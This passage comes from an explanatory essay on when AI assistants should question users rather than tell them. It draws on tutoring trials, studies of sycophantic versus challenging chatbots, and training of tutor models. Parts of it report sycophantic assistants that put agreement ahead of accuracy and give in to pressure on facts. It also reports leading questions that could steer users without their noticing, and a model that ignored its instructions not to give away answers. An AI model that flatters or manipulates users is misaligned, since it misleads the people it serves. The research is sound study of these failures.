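Suppose the owner reads the explanation and replies that 20 per cent is 20 per cent, whichever way the fund moves. A second explanation may well fail too, because the first one depended on the owner knowing that a percentage is always a share of some particular amount. The assistant could ask, "What's 20 per cent of 100? And what's 20 per cent of 80?" Most people can answer both, and a wrong answer to either would show the assistant what to explain.

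An assistant can also put a question inside an explanation, which gives the user something to think about without requiring a reply. VanLehn and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who watched a computer tutor lecture on computer literacy, with probing questions inserted, learned reliably more than students who had a dialogue with the tutor. The questions may have added some content, though. An assistant might tell the fund owner, "What is the second 20 per cent a percentage of? It's a percentage of the 80 you have left, so it only adds 16."

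A follow-up problem, such as one about a 40 per cent fall, could help the owner learn as well as test their understanding. Asher and colleagues' Socratic group may have benefited mainly from the chance to try again, and one more problem takes less time than a series of questions about the old one.

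## Whether people accept being questioned

Most people in the experiments described so far had a reason to keep answering questions, because researchers were paying them or a teacher was in the room. Someone alone with an AI assistant can ignore its questions, demand the answer or close the window. People may therefore learn very little in ordinary use from a method that works well in a trial.

### A tutor that students could ignore

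Khanmigo is the AI tutor that comes with Khan Academy, a website of lessons and practice problems. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were below grade level in mathematics and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and other practice software.

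Khanmigo gave students hints and questions but not answers. For most of the trial, students had to click an icon to open the chat, although buttons such as "Tutor Me" stayed on the screen while they worked.

The grade levels with Khan Academy gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others, a borderline result ($p < 0.10$). The difference was 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more, and only 0.02 SD in the first, indistinguishable from zero.

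For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to their work on exercises. Almost all the students (96 per cent) used Khanmigo at some point, but the median student wrote to it on just one practice day in three, and in 17 per cent of exercise sessions that included a mistake. The table shows what students sent, with examples that the researchers paraphrased.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
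|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo, with no explanation | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Off-task message | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The short answers are hard to interpret. Khanmigo's questions invite replies like "6 x 8", so a student who sends one may be thinking carefully or just trying to get past the question. Other messages are clearer, such as one from a student who told Khanmigo to give them the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again.

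### What the Khanmigo trial can't show

The design doesn't show whether the tutor caused any of the gain. Students in the Khan Academy grades also got practice problems matched to their test scores and worked towards mastering one skill at a time. Either of these could have raised their scores.

Other evidence suggests that Khanmigo added little. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. They cite earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo that estimated 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 in the classrooms that made the best use of practice. Students with Khanmigo who mastered more skills each week gained more on the tests, but among those who mastered equally many skills, students who chatted more did not gain more. Students chose how much to chat, so this is only an association.

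In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the organisation's founder, Sal Khan, accepts that students rarely used the tutor but prefers a larger figure for the whole program, 0.14 SD. He describes this as the gain among students who stayed in the remedial sessions for all of the second year. The researchers calculated it by dividing the average gain of 0.084 SD by the share of terms that students spent in the sessions, about 61 per cent, not by comparing the students who stayed. This method gives too high a figure if students who left kept some of the benefit.

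The trial also doesn't show that the questions discouraged students from using Khanmigo. It had no version of Khanmigo that gave answers, so nobody knows how often students would have used one. In most sessions with a mistake, students never started a conversation, so they saw no questions from Khanmigo in those sessions. They may not have wanted any help, like the students in earlier studies who kept guessing instead of asking for a hint. Or they may have learned in the first few weeks that Khanmigo wouldn't give them what they wanted.

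The extra click to open the chat was probably not the main obstacle. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy began opening the chat automatically soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how many sessions included a message, or in how many messages students sent once they started. They compared the periods before and after the switch, so they could have missed a small effect. Even with the chat open, students still had to decide to ask for help.

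Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way". Khan Academy has since redesigned the program so that Khanmigo takes part in students' practice without being asked.

### A tutor that steps in after a mistake

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a more active tutor in the same district. More than 6,000 middle-school students spent one class period on NUMI, a mathematics program that the researchers built for the study. They randomly gave half the students an AI tutor. After a student's first mistake, the tutor led them through the solution in steps. After later mistakes, it alternated between doing this and letting them review the solution. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after every mistake.

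The researchers also required a random half of the students to get three problems right in a row before moving on. Copying an answer doesn't help much under this rule, because the student still has to solve the next problem alone.

Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next problem right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer but took 2.9 minutes longer. The tutor also affected which students made mistakes, so the groups behind these figures are not entirely comparable.

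The test a week later doesn't have this problem. On a question like the ones in the first exercise, 40 per cent of students who had used the tutor under the rule were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had seen only worked solutions ($p = 0.065$). The two groups did equally well on a similar question from a topic they had not practised. The rule alone did not improve delayed scores, although it made students without the tutor 29 percentage points more likely to get three questions in a row right during the first exercise.

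Here too, the difference between guided steps and telling is small and uncertain, but students did take part. In the first exercise, those with the tutor and the rule went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs in about ten attempts, and 42 per cent typed at least one substantive message about mathematics.

Taking part was also easy. A button marked "Help me get started" brought up a question with two possible first steps, one correct and one a plausible mistake. The student clicked on one, and NUMI showed whether it was right and why. Students could therefore respond without putting their confusion into words, which Khan Academy's leaders say many students found hard with Khanmigo.

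One lesson can't show whether students would put up with being questioned all year. *AI Tutoring After Mistakes* (Oreopoulos, 2026) registers a year-long trial in which the AI appears only after a student makes a mistake. *NUMI*, a trial registered for the 2026–27 school year, aims to find out which features of the tutor make students more willing to work with it.

### Study modes that users choose

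The companies behind the main general assistants have made questioning optional. OpenAI launched a "study mode" for ChatGPT in July 2025. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that a student who asks for the answer is reminded that working it out is a better way to learn. The student can then turn the mode off and ask again. OpenAI describes the mode as combining Socratic questioning, hints and prompts for self-reflection, with quizzes to check what the user has learned. At launch, it was the ordinary model with extra written instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* said this made its behaviour somewhat inconsistent and that the company planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

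Anthropic had introduced a "Learning mode" for its assistant Claude that April, according to the news article *Openai chatgpt ai study mode answer*. Google added Guided Learning to its assistant Gemini in August. Ghahramani (2026) says in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that Google tuned the feature to put building understanding ahead of giving direct answers.

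If questioning is an optional mode, people who don't want to be questioned can avoid it, but it won't reach people who don't know they need it. The fund owner, for example, would have no reason to switch on a study mode. Students who would otherwise copy answers are probably the least likely to turn it on. And a company that asks users of the mode whether they like it will hear mostly from people who wanted to be questioned, so high ratings would not show that everyone else would welcome it.

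Some people choose to learn from an ordinary chatbot, but mainly by asking it to explain things, as most of the AI users did in Contractor and Reyes' experiment. Students who were allowed AI rated the assignment 11 per cent more enjoyable than those who were not. A student who asks for an explanation decides what to ask about and when to stop, and doesn't have to answer any questions.

### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

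Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of Guided Learning in which students did not choose the mode. The trial included 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner, Fab AI, randomly assigned about half the classes to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons. Students in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

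The trial compared Guided Learning with ordinary lessons, so it doesn't show how much of this gain came from the AI's questions. Students with Guided Learning also had tablets or computers, worked in pairs and finished with a class discussion. Their teachers had planned each lesson and written the students' first prompts. A version of Gemini that explained the mathematics instead of asking questions might have done as well in the same lessons. Students who were already stronger in mathematics gained the most, which is disappointing for a method meant to help people who can't follow an explanation alone.

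The students accepted frequent questioning. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76 per cent of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2 per cent. Even so, 69 per cent of the students used it for at least 12 hours, the amount Google had requested. Google contrasts this with voluntary educational technology, which only about 5 per cent of people typically take up.

That comparison makes Guided Learning look better than it should, because the teacher had scheduled the 12 hours of lessons and Google had set up the accounts so that students could not switch to ordinary Gemini.

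The teachers' accounts are better evidence that students liked it. Teachers said students rushed to class and pressed for more time with Gemini, and some classes used it for more than twice the requested hours. But students may have been just as excited about the tablets, and eight weeks may be too short for the novelty to wear off.

Ghahramani also reports that requests for solutions fell from 25 per cent of students' questions in the first week to 10 per cent in the last. Students may have come to prefer working things out, or they may have noticed that asking for the answer didn't work. But in Google's technical report, students focused on getting direct answers in 5 per cent of conversations over the whole trial. That is lower than both weekly figures, so the two sources probably use different measures.

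### Assistants that challenge personal decisions

Students in a mathematics lesson know that someone will check their work, but an adult who tells an assistant about a quarrel with a friend has usually not asked anyone to test their reasoning, and there may be no correct answer to test it against.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied conversations about personal matters over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 adults in the United States to one of three versions of GPT-4o, or to no AI. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging version questioned users' views and gave counterarguments. Each person with an AI had 12 conversations, on topics the researchers chose because the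 person might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than people with either of the other assistants. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), and they became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. A developer who looked only at ratings given after each conversation would have seen the benefits but missed these last two effects.

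About 84 per cent of participants with an AI completed all 12 conversations, and completion rates did not differ significantly between the challenging assistant and the other two versions. However, the researchers paid participants and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing, and nobody could switch to a more agreeable assistant.

In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues did let people choose. Another 500 adults had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the choice of 54.6 per cent. The test statistic in the paper implies that the challenging and neutral assistants got 25 and 20 per cent, in one order or the other, so at least a fifth of people picked the challenging one.

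People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So people seem to want different things from these conversations, and a developer who gives everyone the assistant most people prefer will disappoint nearly half of them.

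Both studies probably make challenges look less welcome than they need to be. The researchers gave the challenging assistant the same instructions to point out flaws and contradictions whether a user's plan was foolish or sensible, and most people would find that tiring. In the choice study, each conversation also lasted only three turns, so a challenge had little time to prove useful.

### An "objective" assistant

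Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested an assistant closer to what developers might want to build. They instructed this "objective" assistant to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate, and stay respectful. If a user pushed back, it was supposed to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason.

They compared it with the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, without special instructions, and with two sycophantic versions. The "soft" version acknowledged the user's view before gently raising any concerns, while the "hard" version put agreement ahead of accuracy.

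In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the assistants, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. In another, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback. Naveed and Fain also tested the assistants on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer.

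| | Objective | No special instructions | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, compared with objective (five-point scale) | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective (five-point scale) | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Policy discussions that lowered the user's confidence | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Improvement in emails (scale of 0 to 5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
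| Factual accuracy under pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |

People who discussed policy with the objective assistant found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three groups found their assistants. They also trusted it less than people trusted the model without special instructions. Still, its average rating for respect was 3.66 out of 5, so they did not exactly dislike it, and they exchanged about as many messages with it as the other groups did with their assistants.

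Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users a good deal. Making such a model more flattering would therefore reduce its accuracy without raising its ratings. Users would rate a more objective version lower, even though it would be more accurate.

The email experiment showed no benefit to offset that drawback. People with the objective assistant added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups, but the final emails were about equally good ($p = 0.96$). However, the emails were easy to write, and an AI grader scored them. Criticism might help more on a harder task, where a writer could miss a serious fault.

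It is also unclear whether people minded the disagreement itself or its tone, because Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both. The results for the soft version suggest that they minded the tone, since it could still raise concerns and people found it about as respectful as the hard version. But it was right only 45 per cent of the time under pressure. None of the four assistants was both gentle and firm about facts, so the experiment does not show whether users would accept one that was.

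### What makes questions easier to accept

People tolerated questions in some of these studies and avoided or resented challenges in others. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but a few differences seem likely to matter.

One factor is whether the person already knows something is wrong. NUMI had just marked its students' answers as incorrect. The adults in Asher and colleagues' experiment, who found Socratic questions less frustrating than explanations, had just failed to write an equation. For them, a question was a way to fix a problem they already had. In the policy discussions and personal dilemmas, the challenge was often the first sign of a problem, and there might not have been one. This is a reason to tell the fund owner that 20 per cent isn't enough before asking them anything.

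People may also be more patient when they know the questions will end. Asher and colleagues' tutor gave the answer after six unsuccessful replies, whereas Khanmigo withheld it no matter how long the student tried. In the British trial of LearnLM, human tutors often stepped in to keep the AI from questioning students who had already solved the problem.

The effort of replying and the time spent waiting also matter. Clicking one of two options is easier than answering Khanmigo's "Can you tell me how you got that?" Heavy use slowed NUMI's website early in the week of the experiment, and the tutor did more to help students recover from mistakes later in the week, when the site ran faster.

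Finally, people want to feel understood. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study often said they chose the sycophantic assistant for this reason. But an assistant can show that it understands a user's goal without endorsing their plan.

Suppose the fund owner says, "I'm moving the money into something riskier until it's gone up 20 per cent and I'm back where I started." An assistant might reply, "You need a 25 per cent rise to get back to where you started, not 20. Another 20 per cent fall would leave you with 64 of your original 100. Could you afford to wait if that happened?" That might be better than praising their determination, as a sycophantic assistant would, or asking them to justify taking any risk at all, as an assistant that challenged every plan might.

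This reply starts from the owner's goal and corrects the figure at once. Its only question is about the owner's circumstances, which the assistant can't know. The owner can answer "yes" or "no", or ignore the question and still have the right number.

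## Whether the lessons apply to claims made outside lessons

The fund owner's mistake is much like a student's, but people also tell assistants about their health, plans and politics, and the tutoring evidence is a less reliable guide to those conversations.

### What tutors can usually assume

The argument from tutoring to assistants is simple. Questions and hints sometimes help students find and correct their own mistakes. People who use assistants make mistakes too, so assistants should sometimes question or hint instead of telling. This relies on four assumptions that usually hold in a lesson:

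- The tutor knows the answer.
- The person wants to learn, or has at least agreed to be taught.
- Someone can check whether an answer is right.
- The person will later have to work without help.

Three other users might make claims outside lessons. One, who takes a statin to lower cholesterol, says, "My statin is giving me muscle pain, so I'm going to stop taking it." Another plans to open a café beside a station and says, "Two thousand commuters walk past every day. If 5 per cent of them buy a £4 coffee, I'll take £400 a day." A third says, "Voting should be compulsory."

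| | Does the assistant know the answer? | Does the user want to learn? | Can anyone check? | Will the user have to manage alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | Yes | Perhaps, but they mainly want to decide what to do | Yes, in seconds | Sometimes |
| Statin | Only for patients in general | They mainly want the pain to stop | Partly, over weeks and with a doctor | Rarely |
| Café | It knows the arithmetic but not the future sales | They want the café to succeed | Only after it opens | Yes, every day |
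| Compulsory voting | There is no agreed answer | They may want to think, argue or hear agreement | Only the factual parts | Yes, but nobody can mark the result |

### When the user knows more than the assistant

Statins cause muscle pain in some people, but in trials many people taking a placebo report it too. An assistant that knows this may still be unable to tell whether a statin is causing a particular user's pain. The user knows relevant details, such as when the pain began and whether they took up running that week.

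The assistant therefore needs to ask, "When did the pain start, and did anything else change around then?" The assistant doesn't know the answer and isn't leading the user toward one, so this isn't Socratic questioning. Tutors ask questions like this to find out what a student thinks, but rarely to find out whether the student is right. The assistant can then tell the user what it knows, including that a doctor can test the idea by pausing the drug or switching to another one.

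The café owner may also know more than the assistant. If they spent a week outside the station counting people with coffee cups, their 5 per cent is better than any general figure the assistant could offer.

An assistant's mistake can be harder to spot in a question than in a statement. If the assistant says that a statin can't be causing the user's pain because the pain started first, the user can reply that it didn't. If the assistant asks, "What else could be causing the pain?", the user may not realise that the assistant has already ruled out the statin.

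A tutor's design can depend on the tutor being right, as in LFTutor, a program that teaches people to recognise fallacies in US presidential debates. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program divides a learner's argument into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption connecting them. If the evidence or the assumption is missing, the program asks for it. If the argument is complete but flawed, the program rebuts it.

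In one example, a learner thinks a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of the candidate was involved in scandals. The tutor asks for cases where the friend's actions harmed the candidate's performance. The learner replies that the candidate's own problems came to light after the friend's scandals.

If that is true, it may be a reasonable answer. But Shi and colleagues assume the learner is wrong and count it as a failure if the tutor changes its position. They have a good reason, since language models often give in to bad arguments. In a real political conversation, however, the same rule could make an assistant keep arguing with someone who had just produced the evidence it asked for. The candidate might also be unfit for office even if the learner's argument is bad.

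Twenty people who tried LFTutor rated it above ordinary language models. Their ratings don't show whether they became better at judging politicians' arguments.

### What can be checked

Part of the café plan is as easy to check as the fund owner's percentage. Suppose each coffee brings in £3 after ingredients, and rent and wages come to £360 a day. The share of commuters who must buy a coffee for the café to break even is

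$$\frac{360}{3 \times 2000} = 0.06$$

or 6 per cent. At 5 per cent, the café would lose £60 a day. The assistant can simply tell the owner this.

An AI assistant can't tell someone opening a café whether 6 per cent of commuters will buy coffee. The owner will find out after opening, but the café's success or failure won't clearly show whether the plan was good, because it could also depend on whether a rival opens or closes next door. A useful reply would give the break-even figure and then ask, "What's your 5 per cent based on?" The owner may have a good answer, or may realise that it was a guess.

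The claim about compulsory voting has factual parts too. Researchers can compare turnout in countries with and without it, and the assistant can correct a user who has the figures wrong. But the user's view also depends on how much they value high turnout compared with the freedom not to vote, and no figure can show that they have weighed these incorrectly.

### Whether the user needs the skill

A student has to take the exam alone, but the fund owner can ask the assistant again next time. Being able to work without help still matters when people don't realise they need to ask, as the fund owner didn't. It also matters for the café owner, who will make dozens of small decisions a day without consulting anyone. The statin user has one decision to make, with a doctor available, so a lesson in pharmacology would probably waste their time.

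Even when people need the skill, an assistant can teach it by telling. When an AI recommends a decision, its explanation usually justifies only its own choice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations in which the AI predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without the AI more than ordinary explanations did, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.

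For the fund owner, such an explanation might begin, "It's natural to expect 20 per cent to be enough, since that's how much the fund fell, but the rise applies to a smaller amount." Asher and colleagues found no gain from explaining a person's own error in algebra, so the benefit may depend on the task.

### When a leading question becomes manipulation

Honest questions about the fund lead only to 25 per cent. In politics, a skilled questioner can lead the same person to opposite conclusions. An assistant could ask a supporter of compulsory voting, "Should the state punish people for staying at home?" and an opponent, "Should politicians be able to ignore people who are too busy to vote?" Each question raises a fair point but leaves out the point behind the other.

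The supposed advantage of Socratic questioning makes this worse, because people who reach a conclusion by answering questions may feel that they worked it out themselves. That is largely true in mathematics, but in the voting example the assistant chose which considerations they would think about, and they may not notice.

A leading question becomes manipulative when it works only because the user misses something, such as an assumption built into the question or a relevant fact the assistant left out. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) deliberately wrote some misleading questions for a fact-checking experiment. One claim was that the television series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, when it is actually set in New York. The misleading advice combined a fact, that the production company works mainly in Los Angeles, with a question about whether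 it wouldn't film the series there. Someone who answers yes is thinking about where the series was filmed, not where the story takes place.

An assistant could avoid manipulating the person who favours compulsory voting by mentioning both considerations and asking which matters more to them. If it has its own view, it can state it openly so that the user can disagree.

### Questions about arguments and questions about facts

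One experiment is often cited in favour of AI that asks questions outside lessons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. One group got no feedback, another got explanations from an AI that was always right, and a third got the relevant information as a question. The third group was better than both of the others at recognising flawed statements. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before they made up their minds.

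This result is encouraging because the questions worked better than correct explanations. But the reported gain is for flawed statements, so part of it may be general suspicion, since people can take a question about an argument as a sign that something is wrong with it.

Sabouri and colleagues' more recent experiment found no benefit from questions. Its 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true, and could ask for advice before giving a final answer. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles, including plain statements of the most important evidence, stepwise reasoning from the evidence to a conclusion, and Socratic questions about what was missing. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the Socratic advice was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?"

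Across all eight styles, the share of correct answers rose from 56 to 72 per cent. The plain and stepwise styles both produced clear gains, though the paper is inconsistent about which helped more. Socratic questions produced no detectable gain in accuracy ($p = 0.57$), but people still became more confident after them, as they did after advice in every other style. People also spent 18 seconds longer on each claim with Socratic questions than with plain statements.

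This was not a very fair test of questioning. The study used only five claims for each style and never swapped them between styles, so the Socratic style may have got harder claims. The advice also ended after one message, whereas a tutor would have responded to the answer.

Still, it probably matters that one experiment used arguments and the other used factual claims. An argument usually contains most of what a person needs to judge its logic, so a question can direct them to the flaw. Judging a factual claim often requires knowledge the person doesn't have. A question about Nike and ASICS won't help much if they have never heard that Phil Knight co-founded Nike.

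The same difference applies to an assistant's users. The café owner can see that the 5 per cent was a guess as soon as someone asks where it came from, but the statin user cannot work out from any series of questions how often people in trials report pain after taking a dummy pill.

### What reduces belief in conspiracy theories

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, far larger than those of most earlier corrections. Many researchers had assumed that people hold such beliefs for reasons that evidence can't change.

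The experiments did not establish why the conversations worked. Participants may have trusted the AI because they thought it was neutral, or become less defensive because it was friendly. The AI may also have worn them down with long replies, or given them good evidence.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 US adults, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. They then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and after talking to the AI.

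The effect held up when the researchers:

- told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds
- presented the conversation as a debate
- told the AI to inform people, not persuade them
- made the AI's replies about half as long
- replaced the conversation with one message written for that participant.

The effect became much weaker only when researchers told the AI to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning. The AI still said the theory was false in that version, so disagreement alone was not enough to produce the full effect.

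These results support telling users the answer, provided the assistant explains its reasoning. They resemble VanLehn and colleagues' physics experiments, where prepared students usually learned as much from well-matched written lessons as from a tutor. The participants in the present results hadn't asked for a lesson, so an explanation can change people's minds even when they didn't set out to learn.

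The first result in the list also matters for manipulation. If an AI remains about as persuasive after people learn its goal, an assistant has little reason to hide its view behind a series of questions.

Costello and colleagues didn't test an AI that only asked questions, so their results don't show how well one would have done. Every participant had answered two open questions before the AI replied, one about the theory and one about the evidence for it. The single message worked without a conversation, but the AI could write it only because it knew the person's reasons. An assistant may need to ask "What makes you think that?" once and then respond to the answer with facts.

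The researchers also measured the effect immediately after the conversation. Believing a conspiracy theory less is an improvement only if the theory is false, and some conspiracies are real. The user in the voting example can learn from evidence how compulsory voting affects turnout, but evidence can't settle a disagreement about values the way it can count against the claim that a secret plot exists.

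### Challenging people's plans

Some researchers want AI to challenge people even when nobody has made a clear mistake. Advait Sarkar, of Microsoft Research, has argued that AI should act as a "provocateur" as well as an assistant. One reason is that people accept wrong suggestions from AI. Another is that people who use AI tend to produce similar work, even when its suggestions are sound. For example, ten people who ask an assistant how to open a café may end up with similar plans.

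Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tried the idea with 24 spreadsheet users. Half chose charities to receive grants, and the other half chose films for a family evening. An AI suggested criteria, and for half the participants, each criterion came with a short criticism, which the researchers called a provocation. One such criticism was that a larger grant might not have a greater impact.

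People who saw provocations produced more varied shortlists, but the differences were not statistically significant. For charities, the median similarity between two people's lists (where 1 means identical) was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them. For films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without them. With only 12 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

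One questionnaire result points the other way. People who saw provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1). They may have relied on the provocations instead of checking for themselves. But this was one of more than 30 questions, so it could easily be a chance result ($p = 0.039$).

The interviews are more informative. Drosos and colleagues identified five conditions that affected how people received a provocation. The only one they varied experimentally was how serious the task was.

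- **Urgency:** People expected to ignore provocations when they were in a hurry, much as they ignore cookie notices.
- **Importance:** They were more willing to think hard about grants than about films.
- **Expertise:** Provocations raised points that newcomers had missed, but people who knew the subject had often thought of them already.
- **Actionability:** Some participants wanted a button that would make the suggested change. Others valued a remark that only made them stop and think.
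- **Responsibility:** People differed over which decisions they felt responsible for. One said it would be hard not to go back over the whole list in case the AI had missed something.

The provocations criticised the AI's suggestions, so participants could agree with them without admitting a mistake of their own. The café owner would hear criticism of their own plan, which is probably harder to accept.

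Drosos and colleagues think that provocations should improve people's own thinking, and that a good shortlist is not enough if people left the reasoning to the software. That makes sense for someone who will make similar decisions for years, but a charity waiting for a grant will care more about whether the shortlist is good.

von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, describe how people reacted to two tools designed for particular subjects. ArtBot asked 13 people questions about works of art, such as whether their interpretation changed once they knew that the artist had worked during a revolution. Privy helped 12 people who build AI products to plan for privacy risks. Some people with expertise found the challenges condescending or redundant, while some novices treated the tools as experts and may have given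 their suggestions too much weight.

If this is typical, challenges most influence the people least able to judge them. The researchers also suspect that general challenges, such as asking "Why?", would have worked less well than questions based on knowledge of the subject, but they did not test this.

### A Socratic essay tutor

Essays are a useful test of questioning without an answer key, because two students can defend opposite conclusions equally well. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested a Socratic chatbot called MAIKE in four Swiss secondary school classes. Students wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with a chatbot. MAIKE looked for weak points in a student's argument, asked about one, and helped the student plan a change.

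The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to MAIKE or to a general educational chatbot built on the same small language model. Because the general chatbot also had instructions not to supply answers or write any of the essay, the comparison tests MAIKE's more elaborate way of choosing questions, not whether questioning is better than telling.

Students with MAIKE talked more about ideas (56 per cent of their messages, against 44 per cent in the other group) and less about matters such as wording. When each student counted equally, the difference was borderline after correction for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.087$).

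The essays did not improve more often with MAIKE than with the general chatbot. After the researchers excluded three students who had barely attempted the task, overall scores rose for 12 of 30 students with MAIKE (40 per cent) and 13 of 32 with the general chatbot (41 per cent). The logic of the argument improved for 17 per cent of the MAIKE group and 34 per cent of the general chatbot group. Overall scores fell for three students with the general chatbot and none with MAIKE, but chance alone would put all three declines in the general chatbot group about 13 per cent of the time.

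As in Chi and colleagues' experiment with biology tutors, getting students to say more of what the researchers wanted did not produce better results. Favero and colleagues suggest that discussion helps when students use it to change their essays. In the MAIKE group, students who more often made a substantial edit after discussing an idea tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49). The group using the general chatbot showed no such pattern (−0.14). This measure was one of 13 the researchers examined, and better writers may find it easier to turn a discussion into a revision. The study also did not test how well students wrote without the chatbot.

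The marking shows that arguments are hard to check. Two teachers scored essays on five qualities. On the essays they both marked, their scores for the use of evidence and the treatment of other viewpoints agreed no more often than they would by chance, so the researchers dropped those two qualities from the results. When an assistant judges a user's argument to be weak, a good teacher might disagree.

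Favero and colleagues point out that MAIKE can also misread an essay and ask about a weakness that isn't there. Students had no way to tell such a question from a good one, because MAIKE never showed them its diagnosis. An assistant could tell the café owner, "I think the plan depends on the 5 per cent, and I can't see where that came from," before asking about it. If the owner had explained the figure earlier, they could then say so.

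## Training a model to teach instead of answer

Most of the AI tutors described so far, including GPT Tutor and the one in Asher and colleagues' experiment, were general models with written instructions to hold back the answer. Such instructions are easy to write, but models don't always follow them. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, when instructed to behave like a tutor, still gave away the solution (known as answer leakage) in 35 per cent of its dialogues.

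The alternative is to change the model itself with reinforcement learning. The model holds many conversations, a program scores each one, and training makes the replies from high-scoring conversations more likely. This takes thousands of conversations, too many to hold with real pupils, so a second language model usually simulates the student.

### How the training works

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to tutor mathematics. Their simulated student was another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve about a quarter of the problems alone. Training repeats five steps:

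1. The tutor and student discuss a problem for up to 16 messages. Sometimes the student begins with an attempt, and sometimes the tutor begins.
2. The student then writes eight full solutions, with the whole conversation still in view. The share that reach the right answer is the solve rate.
3. A third model, the judge, checks whether the tutor leaked the solution and whether it wrote like a good teacher, with short, patient messages that left most of the talking to the student. It makes each check twice, and the dialogue passes only if all four verdicts are favourable.
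4. A program combines the solve rate and the verdict into one reward.
5. The tutor holds eight dialogues about each problem. Training makes what it wrote in the better-than-average ones more likely, and what it wrote in the others less likely.

The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the solve rate, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if the dialogue passes and 0 if it fails, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. A dialogue that passes earns its solve rate, and one that fails earns its solve rate minus $\lambda$.

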